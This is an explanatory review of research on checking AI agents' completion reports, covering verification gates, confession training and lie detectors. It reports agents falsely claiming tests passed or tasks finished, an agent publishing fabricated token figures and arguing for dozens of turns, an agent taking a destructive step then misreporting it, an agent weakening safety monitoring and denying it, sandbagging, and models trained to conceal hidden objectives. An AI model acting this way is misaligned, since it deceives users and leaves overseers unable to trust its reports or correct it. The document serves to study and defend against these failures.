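Across 2,327 sessions, the median index was zero. The index rose as agents strayed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55. A gate might look for planned steps that are missing from the log and check whether the report claims they were done. Part of the correlation may come from how the two quantities are measured, because missing steps make the log a worse match for both the plan and a report that claims those steps.

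The action types are also too broad to show whether an individual claim is true. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the text of the test files. The researchers' method counted both searches and real test runs as running a command. A gate that checked whether the test program had run would have caught the false claim. In another session, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push command. A claim like this is easier to check than the "Done" after 225 passing tests, because the claimed action is missing from the log.

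### A detector for unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues used their classification of errors to build FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It works in three steps:

1. It reads the report and picks out the claims that it can check.
2. It compares each claim with the conversation and tool records from before the report. The classification tells it what to look for, such as a test result from an older version of the code.
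3. It labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence for its verdict.

For a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 labelled claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
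| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| False-positive rate | 2.24% | 4.17% |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge claims from the same collection, and it caught only 41% of the unsupported claims in their sample. The samples and labelling rules differed, but the gap suggests that operators need to test each checker separately, even when the records are similar.

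FaithDetector's 2.24% false-positive rate applies to single claims, while a developer receives a whole report. The reports in the test had 2,356 / 409 ≈ 5.8 claims on average. If errors are independent, the chance that FaithDetector flags at least one claim in a report of this length with no unfaithful claims is:

1 − 0.9776^5.8 ≈ 12%

The 409 reports in this test included at least 247 clean ones. If each of the 42 false alarms fell in a different clean report, the share of clean reports flagged would be at most 17%. The share is lower if several false alarms fell in the same report.

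Faulty reports are easier to catch than individual faulty claims because many reports contain more than one faulty claim. FaithDetector would catch at least one in about 94% of faulty reports, given the numbers of unfaithful claims found in the random sample and again assuming independent errors. Of 1,000 reports, about 372 would be faulty. A gate that held every report with a flagged claim would hold about 350 of these and 77 clean ones, for a precision of 82%. If only 5% of reports were faulty, it would hold about 47 faulty reports and 116 clean ones, and its precision would fall to 29%.

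Some false alarms come from requiring too much evidence. FaithDetector flagged an agent's report that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file.

Gates could raise more false alarms in real use than the test did. The researchers scored only claims they had labelled, so an alarm about any other statement did not count as an error. They also excluded claims that the records could not settle, which a gate in real use has to handle. They warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is. They compared two complete methods, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from classifying errors.

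### When the record itself misleads

A checker can also fail if an agent's own guess becomes part of the record. Crosley, in *The Fabrication Firewall*, describes such a case from February 2026. A user had given Claude Code access to several publishing services and a memory file that carried notes from one session to the next. The error grew in three steps:

1. In one session, the agent estimated how many tokens it had processed by dividing the size of its log files by four. It saved the inflated result in the memory file as a finding.
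2. A later session read the number as an established fact and published it.
3. The next session found the number in both the memory file and the published articles, and treated the match as confirmation.

Over 72 hours, the agent published false technical claims on eight platforms. It reported a session of 196,626 tokens as 12 million, and later claimed sessions of a trillion. When the user questioned the numbers, the agent argued for more than 50 turns before it ran the command that shows actual token use.

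Crosley puts the final error at a factor of 83,000, the ratio of a trillion to 12 million. But 12 million was itself one of the agent's false figures. Compared with the 196,626 tokens, the error was a factor of about five million. Crosley's account is also second-hand, based on a public issue in Claude Code's GitHub repository.

A gate that compared the article with the memory file would have found support for the claim. Crosley instead recommends holding any command that reaches an outside system until a person approves it, whether or not the content looks accurate. This would have delayed publication, but a reviewer who relied on the memory file could still have approved the false number. A gate that checked entries before the agent saved them would address the error earlier. It could require a source for each number, so that in the next session the agent would see that the number was estimated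 from file sizes rather than measured.

An accurate log can also mislead if it covers the wrong system. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers. One researcher emailed an agent a fictional password and later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped the email program's setup on its own computer and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

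The agent's log would show a successful reset, which could seem to support its claim. A gate would have had to check the provider's mailbox to find that the message was still there. Agents can also make false claims about the safeguards themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether an agent would reveal private details from its owner's email. The agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it, including the number and the owner's bank details. A gate that searched outgoing messages for the number could have stopped the email however the researcher asked for it, so it is useful to check the output as well as the request. The researchers were looking for failures and had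 set aside the agent software's security advice, so their cases cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

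## Trials of gates that hold back unsupported completion claims

FaithDetector labels claims in reports that agents have already sent. In the trials below, a gate could withhold a report, and the agent could then keep working. These trials can therefore also measure how much work agents still finish when a gate intervenes.

### Checksums, exit codes and recorded test runs

The simplest gates need only a few lines of code. One such gate calculates a checksum, a hash of the file's whole contents, before and after the web shop's agent edits the login page. If the two checksums match, the file hasn't changed and a report that the agent updated it is false. Different checksums show only that the file changed, and the change could be as small as an added space.

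A command returns an exit code when it finishes, normally 0 for success and another number for failure. If the test command returns 1, the gate can reject the claim "all tests pass" without interpreting the printed output.

*TruthGuard*, a small tool by Roman Belov for the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, makes both checks. It also runs the project's tests before each commit and blocks the commit if they fail, but by default it allows the commit if it finds no tests.

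Another small tool, *mcp-truth-check*, also considers when the tests ran. A language model may help to extract claims from the agent's message, but fixed rules decide the verdict. For "all tests pass", the rules are:

| What the tool has on record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A matching test run succeeded after the last edit | Supported |
| A matching test run failed | Contradicted |
| A test run succeeded, but the agent edited the code afterwards | Refused, because the run is out of date |
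| No test run | Unproven, and the agent must run the tests before it can finish |

The tool also does not judge claims such as "this is cleaner". According to its documentation, an agent can avoid being caught by making only such vague claims. If the tool's checker crashes, it lets claims through unchecked.

### "Zero false positives" after eight blocks

Belov reports "zero false positives" from two days of use on one project. In that time, *TruthGuard* blocked five commits with failing tests and three dangerous commands, such as one that overwrites a shared repository's history. If these eight blocks were a random sample, the tool's precision could be as low as 69%. Its false-positive rate is unknown because Belov does not report how many acceptable actions the tool checked. None of the eight blocks stopped a false statement, so they are not evidence that the tool catches false reports.

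The developer of *mcp-truth-check* tested it on 84 recorded runs in which an agent claimed success but had failed the task. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub. The tool caught a false claim about creating, deleting or editing a file in 17% of the runs, and flagged no true claims as false. An agent can edit the files it names and still fail to fix the bug, so a check of file changes will miss many false reports of success.

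The developer also keeps a set of test cases that includes statements the tool once wrongly contradicted, and rejects any new version that contradicts one of them. This prevents old errors from returning, but zero errors on these cases is only weak evidence that the tool will handle new ones correctly.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, measured how misleading such a score can be. They studied a catalogue of automated tasks, each with a gate that checked the finished work, and found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 files that a program had emptied or filled with meaningless text, which gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the error rate. They then tested the same gates on files that kept their structure but had their content removed, and the gates accepted 14 of 60 (23%). One was a data-processing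 agreement with every required heading and no text underneath.

The 2.2% bound applied only to the first kind of damage. Many of the defects arose because a check can pass when the thing it should check is missing, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call vacuity. "Every entry in the accounts balances" is true of an empty ledger, so an agent could pass that gate by deleting the accounts. "No test failed" is also true if no tests ran. A gate for the web shop should therefore require a minimum number of completed tests as well as no failures.

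The surrounding software can introduce the same fault. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped" or "neutral". A gate that finds no evidence must therefore report a failure.

An agent may also supply false evidence. During development of the system in *Nidus* (2026), an agent submitted a record marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The developers changed the gate so that it accepted only evidence from an actual test run.

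### A condition fixed before the task

A test command usually finishes before the agent writes its report, but other operations take effect later. If the web shop's agent asks a storage service to copy a file to another site, the service may accept the request at once but take half a minute to move the data. During that time, the log contains a successful call although the file has not arrived.

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) built a gate for this situation and tested it on a live data service that spans several storage sites. Before the agent starts, an operator fills in a "completion contract" with a condition that a program can check, a deadline, and instructions for what to do if the task fails. For the request "replicate this file to site B and confirm that it arrived", the condition is that the file at site B has the expected number of bytes.

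A separate program checks the condition every three seconds until the deadline, which was 30 seconds in the trial. It can read the service's state but cannot change it, and neither its readings nor its verdicts enter the agent's context. The agent's own report has no effect on the verdict, which is one of the following:

- **Fulfilled:** the condition held at an observation no later than the deadline.
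- **Violated:** the program could read the state, but the condition did not hold at any observation in time.
- **NotDetermined:** the program did not get enough readable observations to decide.

If the file arrives after the deadline, the first attempt stays recorded as Violated, but the gate can still accept a later attempt. The gate never counts a failed reading as a success.

### Five ways to accept a completion report

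Orzechowski and colleagues first ran the agents without a gate and compared five ways of deciding whether a task was complete. Seven models each attempted the copying task eight times, and the file arrived in time in 33 of the 56 trials. In a second set of 56 trials, the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, so no file could arrive before the deadline. In a third set, agents had to delete a file from every site, and they succeeded in 40 of 56 trials.

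| How the task was accepted | Copying: misses, of 23 | Copying: false alarms, of 33 | Delayed copying: misses, of 56 | Deletion: misses, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No call fails and the service looks healthy | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| A transcript judge accepts the report | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
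| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used the repeated readings to define which trials had succeeded, so that method's results had to match the correct answers. The zeros in the last row therefore do not measure its accuracy.

In the nine false alarms in the first row, the file arrived but the agent never reported success. Health monitoring did worst when the transfer was delayed, because every call succeeded and every part of the service was working.

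The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read the agent's log and final answer but not the state of the service. In the ordinary trials, it let no failed copies through, but it also withheld 20 of the 33 successful ones (61%). In four of those 20 cases, the judge's answer was unreadable, which the researchers counted as undecided. In the deletion task, the judge accepted none of the 40 successes. It ruled that five had failed and reached no decision on the other 35.

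A single reading worked well for copying but missed 9 of the 16 failed deletions. The contract requires only one satisfactory observation before the deadline, so these nine readings were probably taken after the deadline or covered only part of the condition. A developer who tested this method only on copying would not have found the problem.

### False reports after a correct reading

One might expect agents to report falsely because they did not look. But in 20 of the 21 false reports on the copying task, the agent had read something back from the service first:

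| What the agent had read | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target site held nothing | 6 |
| The service had accepted the transfer job | 5 |
| The file had arrived, but after the deadline | 5 |
| The folder contained some data, which the agent took to be the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

In six cases the agent had the right evidence and reported the opposite. In nine, it relied on a reading that did not answer the question. The five late arrivals are less serious because the ordinary prompt did not mention the deadline, so "the file has arrived" may have been true when the agent wrote it. The paper is inconsistent about the number of late arrivals, since its text counts only four.

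Coding agents also make false claims of success when they control robots. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82% of its failed attempts, and OpenAI's Codex did so in 71% of its own. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. A separate checker can therefore help even without new evidence.

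Orzechowski and colleagues also tested whether clearer instructions would solve the problem. In another 112 trials, half of the agents received the ordinary prompt. The other half received the same prompt plus the exact target, condition and deadline, and an instruction to keep checking until the task succeeded or time ran out.

| | Ordinary prompt, 56 trials | Exact condition in the prompt, 56 trials |
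|---|---|---|
| Agent chose the wrong target | 10 | 0 |
| Agent did not start a transfer | 11 | 5 |
| Task failed | 23 | 8 |
| Failed task reported as complete | 23 | 6 |

The extra information mainly helped agents do the task. For example, some agents had given a site's readable name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but moved no data. This mistake disappeared when the prompt included the exact target. But informed agents that failed still usually reported success. Operators can therefore reduce failures by giving clear conditions, but they still need the gate for those that remain.

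### What happened when the gate could intervene

In new trials, the gate released the agent's report only after a Fulfilled verdict. If an attempt failed, the next step depended on the evidence. When the agent had not made a valid request for the right target, the gate retried with the correct identifier. When the request was valid but the service was slow, the gate kept checking. If the cause was unclear, it checked the state once more. It allowed up to three cycles, with a limit of 120 seconds.

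| Result with the gate | Ordinary copying, 56 trials | Delayed copying, 56 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted on the first attempt | 27 | 0 |
| Accepted after recovery | 29 | 53 |
| Ended as unverified | 0 | 3 |

Later observations contradicted none of the 109 reports the gate accepted, which puts a 95% upper bound of 3.4% on the rate of contradicted reports. The gate also accepted all 50 deletion trials, again with no later contradiction.

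Recovering from failures mattered as much as blocking claims. Of the 29 ordinary copying trials that failed at first, 16 needed the agent to act again and 13 needed only another check. A gate that always waited would have completed at most 40 of the 56 tasks, because waiting does not start a transfer that the agent never requested. Always rerunning the agent would have repeated work unnecessarily in the 13 trials that needed only another check.

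The gate raised spending by 5% to 17% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models for which the researchers recorded charges. The checking took little computing power, and one program could monitor 100 tasks with about a third of a processor core. But users had to wait longer, and the gate could not make a delayed transfer meet its original deadline.

The gate guarantees only the condition in the contract. For copying, that condition is about the file's size, so a corrupted file of the right length would pass. Later observations would also miss the error, because they check the same condition. The condition also does not limit how the agent does the task. During the study, agents attempted 117 calls to tools outside the set for their task, including 64 to an operation that sets storage rules. A separate restriction on tools blocked these calls.

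Someone also has to write the condition that the gate checks. In a pilot, a language model reconstructed the correct contract from all 112 requests, but those requests were generated from two templates. The right condition is less obvious for a request such as "make the login page secure."

### A similar gate without a comparison

Orzechowski and colleagues took the basic design from *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026). In that system, a working agent can propose marking a task complete, but only a separate verifier can accept the proposal. The verifier cannot change the work. If it could repair a fault and then approve the result, the log would no longer separate checking from repair.

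The verifier accepts a proposal only if eleven conditions all hold. For example, the agent must have supplied enough evidence, the facts about the task must be up to date, and no known obstacle can remain. The verifier reads the agents' claims and evidence records, whereas Orzechowski and colleagues' program reads the service itself. The verifier therefore depends more on the quality of the records, but it can also handle tasks whose results no program can measure directly.

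The paper reports that 1,791 of 1,800 checks, or 99.5%, ended in acceptance. This rate does not measure how many accepted tasks were complete. A task can go through several checks. Of the 1,801 recorded checks, 1,762 came from a single reporting process and only 17 came from production work. The study has no trials without the gate, so it cannot show whether the gate reduced false reports, and the paper does not claim that it did.

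It also describes a second checker, which could issue warnings but not block anything. This checker flagged 518 of 2,044 cases as risky, and only two of those warnings were correct. If it had been able to block, it would have stopped 258 acceptable cases for each faulty one. The developers kept it limited to warnings.

### Fewer false reports, but no finished tasks

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) reports that false completion claims fell from 33.7% to 0.67% of runs on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. However, the gated system solved none of the tasks.

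The system, called Autopilot, first has a language model turn the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a program can run. It reports "done" only after every check has run and passed. Deng proves that such a report is always true if three assumptions hold:

1. If a check passes, the condition it tests is true.
2. The system can report "done" only after every check on its path has run and passed.
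3. The conditions together imply the user's goal.

In the proof, the second assumption means that a report of "done" implies every check passed. The first assumption means that every condition is then true, and the third means that the goal is therefore met. The third assumption is the hardest to guarantee, because a language model writes the plan. In an early test, the user asked for a file called `hello.py`, but the plan checked for `hellopy.py`. The agent created the wrong file, passed every check and reported success.

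Deng therefore added an audit of the plan before work starts. A short program searches the plan for the file names and certain other requirements given in the user's request. If it finds no fault, a language model looks for missing requirements. If either stage rejects the plan, the run ends without a claim of success.

The main trial used three models, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 20 small programming tasks. Each model attempted each task five times with each of three systems, with ten minutes allowed per attempt. The gated system was compared with StateFlow, which also works through a series of steps but does not enforce the checks, and Reflexion, which has the agent review its own attempts and try again. Work counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

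| Result, of 1,050 runs | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and reported as done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Wrong but reported as done | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct but not reported as done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stopped without claiming success | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of "done" reports that were false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

The paper lists 85 correct reports for Autopilot, but with that number its counts add up to 1,055 runs instead of 1,050. A count of 80 fits both the total and the success rate that Deng gives for the small tasks.

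Over all tasks, Autopilot made 253 fewer false completion reports than StateFlow, but also 213 fewer correct ones. In 745 of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs, it stopped without claiming success, and its completion reports in the other five were all false. Its false-report rate of 0.67% is a share of all runs, so a system that rarely reports success will score well on this measure.

Most runs ended before the agent had done anything. The plan audit caused 866 of Autopilot's 928 stops. The small tasks accounted for 183 of the stops, so the audit ended at least 683 of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs. Deng attributes the difference from StateFlow to the enforced checks, but StateFlow also lacked the plan audit. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from catching false reports and how much came from stopping runs before work began.

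In a smaller trial, the audit mistakenly blocked 7 of 35 runs in which the agent would have produced correct work. On the small programming tasks, all three systems made few false reports, and Autopilot's rate of 1.7% was not clearly different from StateFlow's 3.3%.

Deng argues that an unfinished task is better than a wrong one when nobody is watching, because a person can finish it later. This is reasonable if a false report could put broken code into use. But a company that has to do all 750 tasks by hand gains nothing from the agent and could get the same protection by not running it.

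The trial also shows why testers should check extreme results. At first, both comparison systems appeared to make false reports every time. An invalid setting had stopped the models from producing any output, and the scoring program had counted the empty results as false reports. Deng corrected the setting and repeated all 2,100 runs.

### Why some gates stop good work

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopSkill*, found a similar problem with a different cause. Their gate accepts a step only if the identifiers of the task, the code change, the report and the review all match. This prevents an agent from using a review of an older version to approve a newer one. They compared it with two simpler arrangements on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with a limit of 30 minutes:

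| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One coding agent | 14 of 20 |
| A coding agent and a reviewer | 11 of 19 |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 |

LoopSkill did not give final approval to any of its 19 runs, including the seven with correct code. In eight of the 19, the fault was in the records of the code change or the report. For instance, the agent had to supply a checksum of its work and picked the wrong one from several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that software should fill in such values, because a language model that can repair code may still copy an identifier into the wrong field.

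The study is too small to rank the three arrangements reliably. The researchers planned 140 runs but cut this to 60 after seeing some of the results, and they call the comparison exploratory. The complete lack of approvals is harder to attribute to chance.

In these stalled systems, a language model wrote the checks or assembled the records. The storage trial and Liu (2026), *When May an Agent Stop?*, used conditions that people had prepared. Liu's agents answered questions about simulated data, such as which items had the highest totals. For each part of an answer, the agent had to cite the tool results it had used and name the calculation. A program then checked that the cited results existed and concerned the right items and dates, and repeated the calculation. If any check failed, the agent received the reasons and could continue.

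Half of the 132 runs started with all the necessary evidence and half with some of it missing. Liu compared the gate with an existing controller and with a transcript judge:

| | Unsupported answers released, of 66 | Supported answers withheld at the start, of 66 | Supported answers completed, of 132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Transcript judge | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Liu's gate | 0 | 0 | 97 |

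This gate stopped the unsupported answers without reducing the number of completed ones. It used about 4,700 more tokens per run than the controller, which cost about a quarter of a cent. The transcript judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, unlike the judge in the storage trial, whose errors were nearly always from being too strict, so such judges don't all err in the same way. Liu planted the faults and specified in advance what each answer had to contain, which made the gate's task easier than it would be for an open-ended request.

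A gate also needs to be able to block work that fails its check. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) counted cases in which faulty code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. There were 31 in 1,800 runs of a simple loop, 14 when the system added a reviewer, and 2 when work could not proceed without the reviewer's approval. The two setups with a reviewer used similar amounts of computing, so the drop from 14 to 2 appears to come from enforcement rather than extra review. The trial covered 24 tasks and one family of models.

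Gates for more varied tasks have had smaller effects. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that operates phone apps. Before accepting a claim of completion, the agent's software examines the last screen of each app the agent used. If the user asked for an action on every item in a list and the agent left the repetition to the software, the software also checks that it reached the end of the list. When the evidence is insufficient, the agent reports the task as unverified. On a standard set of 116 phone tasks, these checks reduced false completion claims by about a third, while the success rate stayed similar.

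## Experiments on whether a model's account of itself can be trusted

A gate can't check some claims against the log, such as an agent's claim that it considered a security risk and ruled it out. The gate could query the agent about whether its report is accurate and release the report only if the agent confirms it. This helps only if the agent can judge its report correctly and discloses any faults it finds.

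### Three reasons a self-report may be wrong

Suppose the web shop's agent reports that all tests pass when two of them fail. The same false sentence can have different causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | What happened | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the information | The test program crashed before it reached the two failing tests | A complete test run |
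| The agent misreads its own record | The output lists both failures, but the agent takes them for warnings | A fixed rule, or a different model |
| The agent says what it does not believe | The agent recognizes the failures and reports success anyway | Training that rewards admissions, or a lie detector |

An agent's outward behavior often doesn't show why it made a false report. In the storage trial, the agents that read contrary evidence and still reported success could have misread the evidence or ignored it.

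Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a test aimed at the last cause. The model takes measurements and reports them to an auditor, but has a reason to falsify them because regulators might otherwise shut down its organization. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when the prompt pushed it strongly towards its goal. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safety training, did so in 93% of runs without that push.

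The auditor then questioned the model. Without the push, GPT-5 stuck to a false value in 3% of runs and the helpful-only version did so in 93%. These rates are the same as before the questioning, so asking again seems to have exposed very few of the false reports.

### Why a second check may add little

Suppose a gate uses two checks, each of which misses 10% of false reports. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 10% × 10% = 1% of false reports. If they always miss the same reports, they jointly miss 10%, and the second check is useless. For two checks with the same miss rate p, and a correlation ρ between their misses:

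P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the two checks jointly miss 5.5%, halfway between the 1% for independent checks and the worst case of 10%.

Two checks that use the same model can make the same errors. An agent that mistook two test failures for warnings will probably do so again when the gate triggers a second check, and so will a fresh copy that reads the same log. A different model may read the log correctly. Tan and colleagues found that, on factual questions, a second model often did not repeat the first one's consistent errors.

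Checks can also share errors because they use the same record. If the log omits the two failures, no model can find them there. Only new evidence helps, and the published articles that Claude Code took as confirmation of a number it had invented were not new evidence.

Developers can measure the overlap directly by running both checks on, say, 200 reports known to be false and counting those that both miss. If each check has a 10% miss rate, independent checks would both miss about 2 reports, while checks that always fail together would both miss 20.

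### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit their faults. A confession is a second output, separate from the main answer, that training rewards only for honesty. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks it for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists all the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
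4. A separate reward model grades the list for completeness, the analysis for accuracy, and the uncertainties for coverage.

Because the grade affects only the confession, a model that cheats on a task keeps whatever reward it got for cheating and earns another for admitting it. Grading the confession does not require knowing in advance whether the model cheated, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks.

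OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model could not count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the length requirement.

In one experiment on tasks of this kind, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that was bad at counting to grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, and the judge detected fewer of the faulty answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

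In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers report more mixed results on other tests, using a newer training run. On most tests, the trained model more often named its bad behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction. It did so less often on a test of sandbagging (performing badly on purpose), where the prompt warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. That admission would be enough for a gate that only has to stop wrong answers, but not for an auditor who wants to know the motive.

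### What the 4.4% measures

OpenAI reports an average "false negative" rate of 4.4% across its tests. Elsewhere a false-negative rate is usually the share of faulty items that a check misses, which would mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour. But OpenAI defines its figure as the probability that the model misbehaves and then does not confess:

P(misbehaves and does not confess) = P(misbehaves) × P(does not confess, given that it misbehaved)

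The second factor is the one that a gate designer needs, and it depends on how often the model misbehaved:

| Share of answers with misbehaviour | Share of misbehaviour not confessed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.8% | 91% |
| 20% | 22% | 78% |
| 10% | 44% | 56% |
| 4.4% | 100% | 0% |

The tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the bottom row is unlikely, but the 4.4% alone is compatible with any row in the table. It also doesn't measure how often the model confesses to faults it did not commit.

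### Whether honesty is the easiest course

A model could learn to fool the confession grader, just as it learned to fool the judge of its answers. Barak and colleagues argue that it usually won't, because telling the truth is easier than maintaining a lie. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. Denying the trick in the confession might also fool the grader 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how the trick works, and the grader can easily check the explanation. If the grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time, training favours honest confessions.

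Critics object that this argument covers only faults that the grader has a fair chance of finding. If the model confesses nothing, the grader has to search the whole answer for a fault, which is as hard as before. Suppose the grader would find a subtle fault only 1% of the time, but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time. The model would then be rewarded 99% of the time for staying silent and 95% of the time for being honest, so training would favour silence.

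Developers could change the balance with a penalty for omissions. If an accepted confession earns 1 point, a misunderstood one earns 0 and a discovered omission costs L points, honesty pays better when:

0.95 > 0.99 − 0.01 × L

The penalty therefore has to be more than four times the reward. For a fault the grader would find only once in 10,000 times, the penalty would have to be about 500 times the reward. A grader with more computing time than the model could also find more omissions. Both sides can therefore be right about different faults. The argument from ease is convincing for an obvious trick, such as a false word count, but much weaker for a subtle error in a long piece of work.

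Another criticism is that confession training may make models more thorough without making them more honest. In Barak and colleagues' comparison, the trained model more often named the bad behaviour as a failure, while the untrained model more often wrote that it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. A model that searched its answer more carefully would show the same improvement. To test honesty, researchers need a situation in which the untrained model lies in its confession, so that there is a lie for the training to correct. The word-count experiment comes closer, since the model was already deceiving the judge grading its answers, but it had no comparison run without confession training.

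The distinction matters less for a gate, because thorough confessions are useful there too, but it affects which errors remain. According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in having the same model write the answer and the confession, because it can draw on reasoning it never wrote down. But it may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error, so a gate that relies on confessions needs another check for honest mistakes.

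### Admitting a hidden objective

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) instructed GPT-4.1 to pursue a hidden objective, such as sending a suspicious link to a user it was tutoring, and to keep that objective secret. When asked directly afterwards, the model always denied having one.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 770 short conversations about school subjects, none of which involved hidden objectives. In half of them the assistant gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it answered truthfully when the user asked whether its answer was right. After this training, direct questioning identified the runs with a hidden objective with an F1 of 98%, and the model falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the runs without one. It also revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

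This is good evidence that training can reduce deliberate concealment. However, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat something it could still read. The experiment does not show that a model would detect its own mistake or an objective it had picked up in training. The training also taught the model to give some wrong answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that kind of side effect by training a separate add-on to report honestly. The add-on is switched off while the main model works, so training the add-on cannot change that work.

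### Lie detectors

A lie detector does not depend on the model's willingness to confess. In *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested four of them:

- **A judge that reads the reasoning.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's written reasoning and its answer, then rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
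- **The Apollo probe.** This activation probe reads the model's internal activity while it writes the answer.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe.** The tester asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and a probe reads the model's activity as it answers yes or no.
- **Unrelated questions.** The tester asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and a classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that is typical after a lie.

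In the first experiment, 31 open-weight models received instructions to lie in reply to trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

In the second, the researchers trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One version assumed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another deliberately answered maths questions wrongly if they were in English. This table shows balanced accuracy, for which a coin toss scores 50%:

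| Detector | Prompted lies, reported median | Prompted lies, the two original Qwen models | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 84% and 95% | 52% |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 88% and 93% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 76% and 80% | 50% |
| Judge that reads the reasoning | not given | 95% and 97% | 82% |

The paper describes the first column as results for the original models, but these medians do not match its detailed results for those two models, which are in the second column. The three detectors that rely on activations or probabilities did much worse on trained lies compared with either baseline.

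Part of the Apollo probe's problem was its threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary text and which did not suit these models. The probe still ranked a random trained lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer 75% of the time. The threshold also affected the probe's original results, in which it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code calculated the threshold differently from how the paper described it. When they corrected this, the share of lies caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

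The researchers gave an original Qwen model the hidden-gender behaviour through its prompt to test whether training made the lies harder to detect. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 85%, so training probably caused its decline. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions stayed at about 50%, so they seem to fail on this type of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it.

### Proving that a model lied

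Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To label a statement as a lie, they have to know what the model believes, and any method that establishes this is already a kind of lie detector. The test therefore cannot include lies that no existing method can expose, which are the ones a better detector would be most useful for catching.

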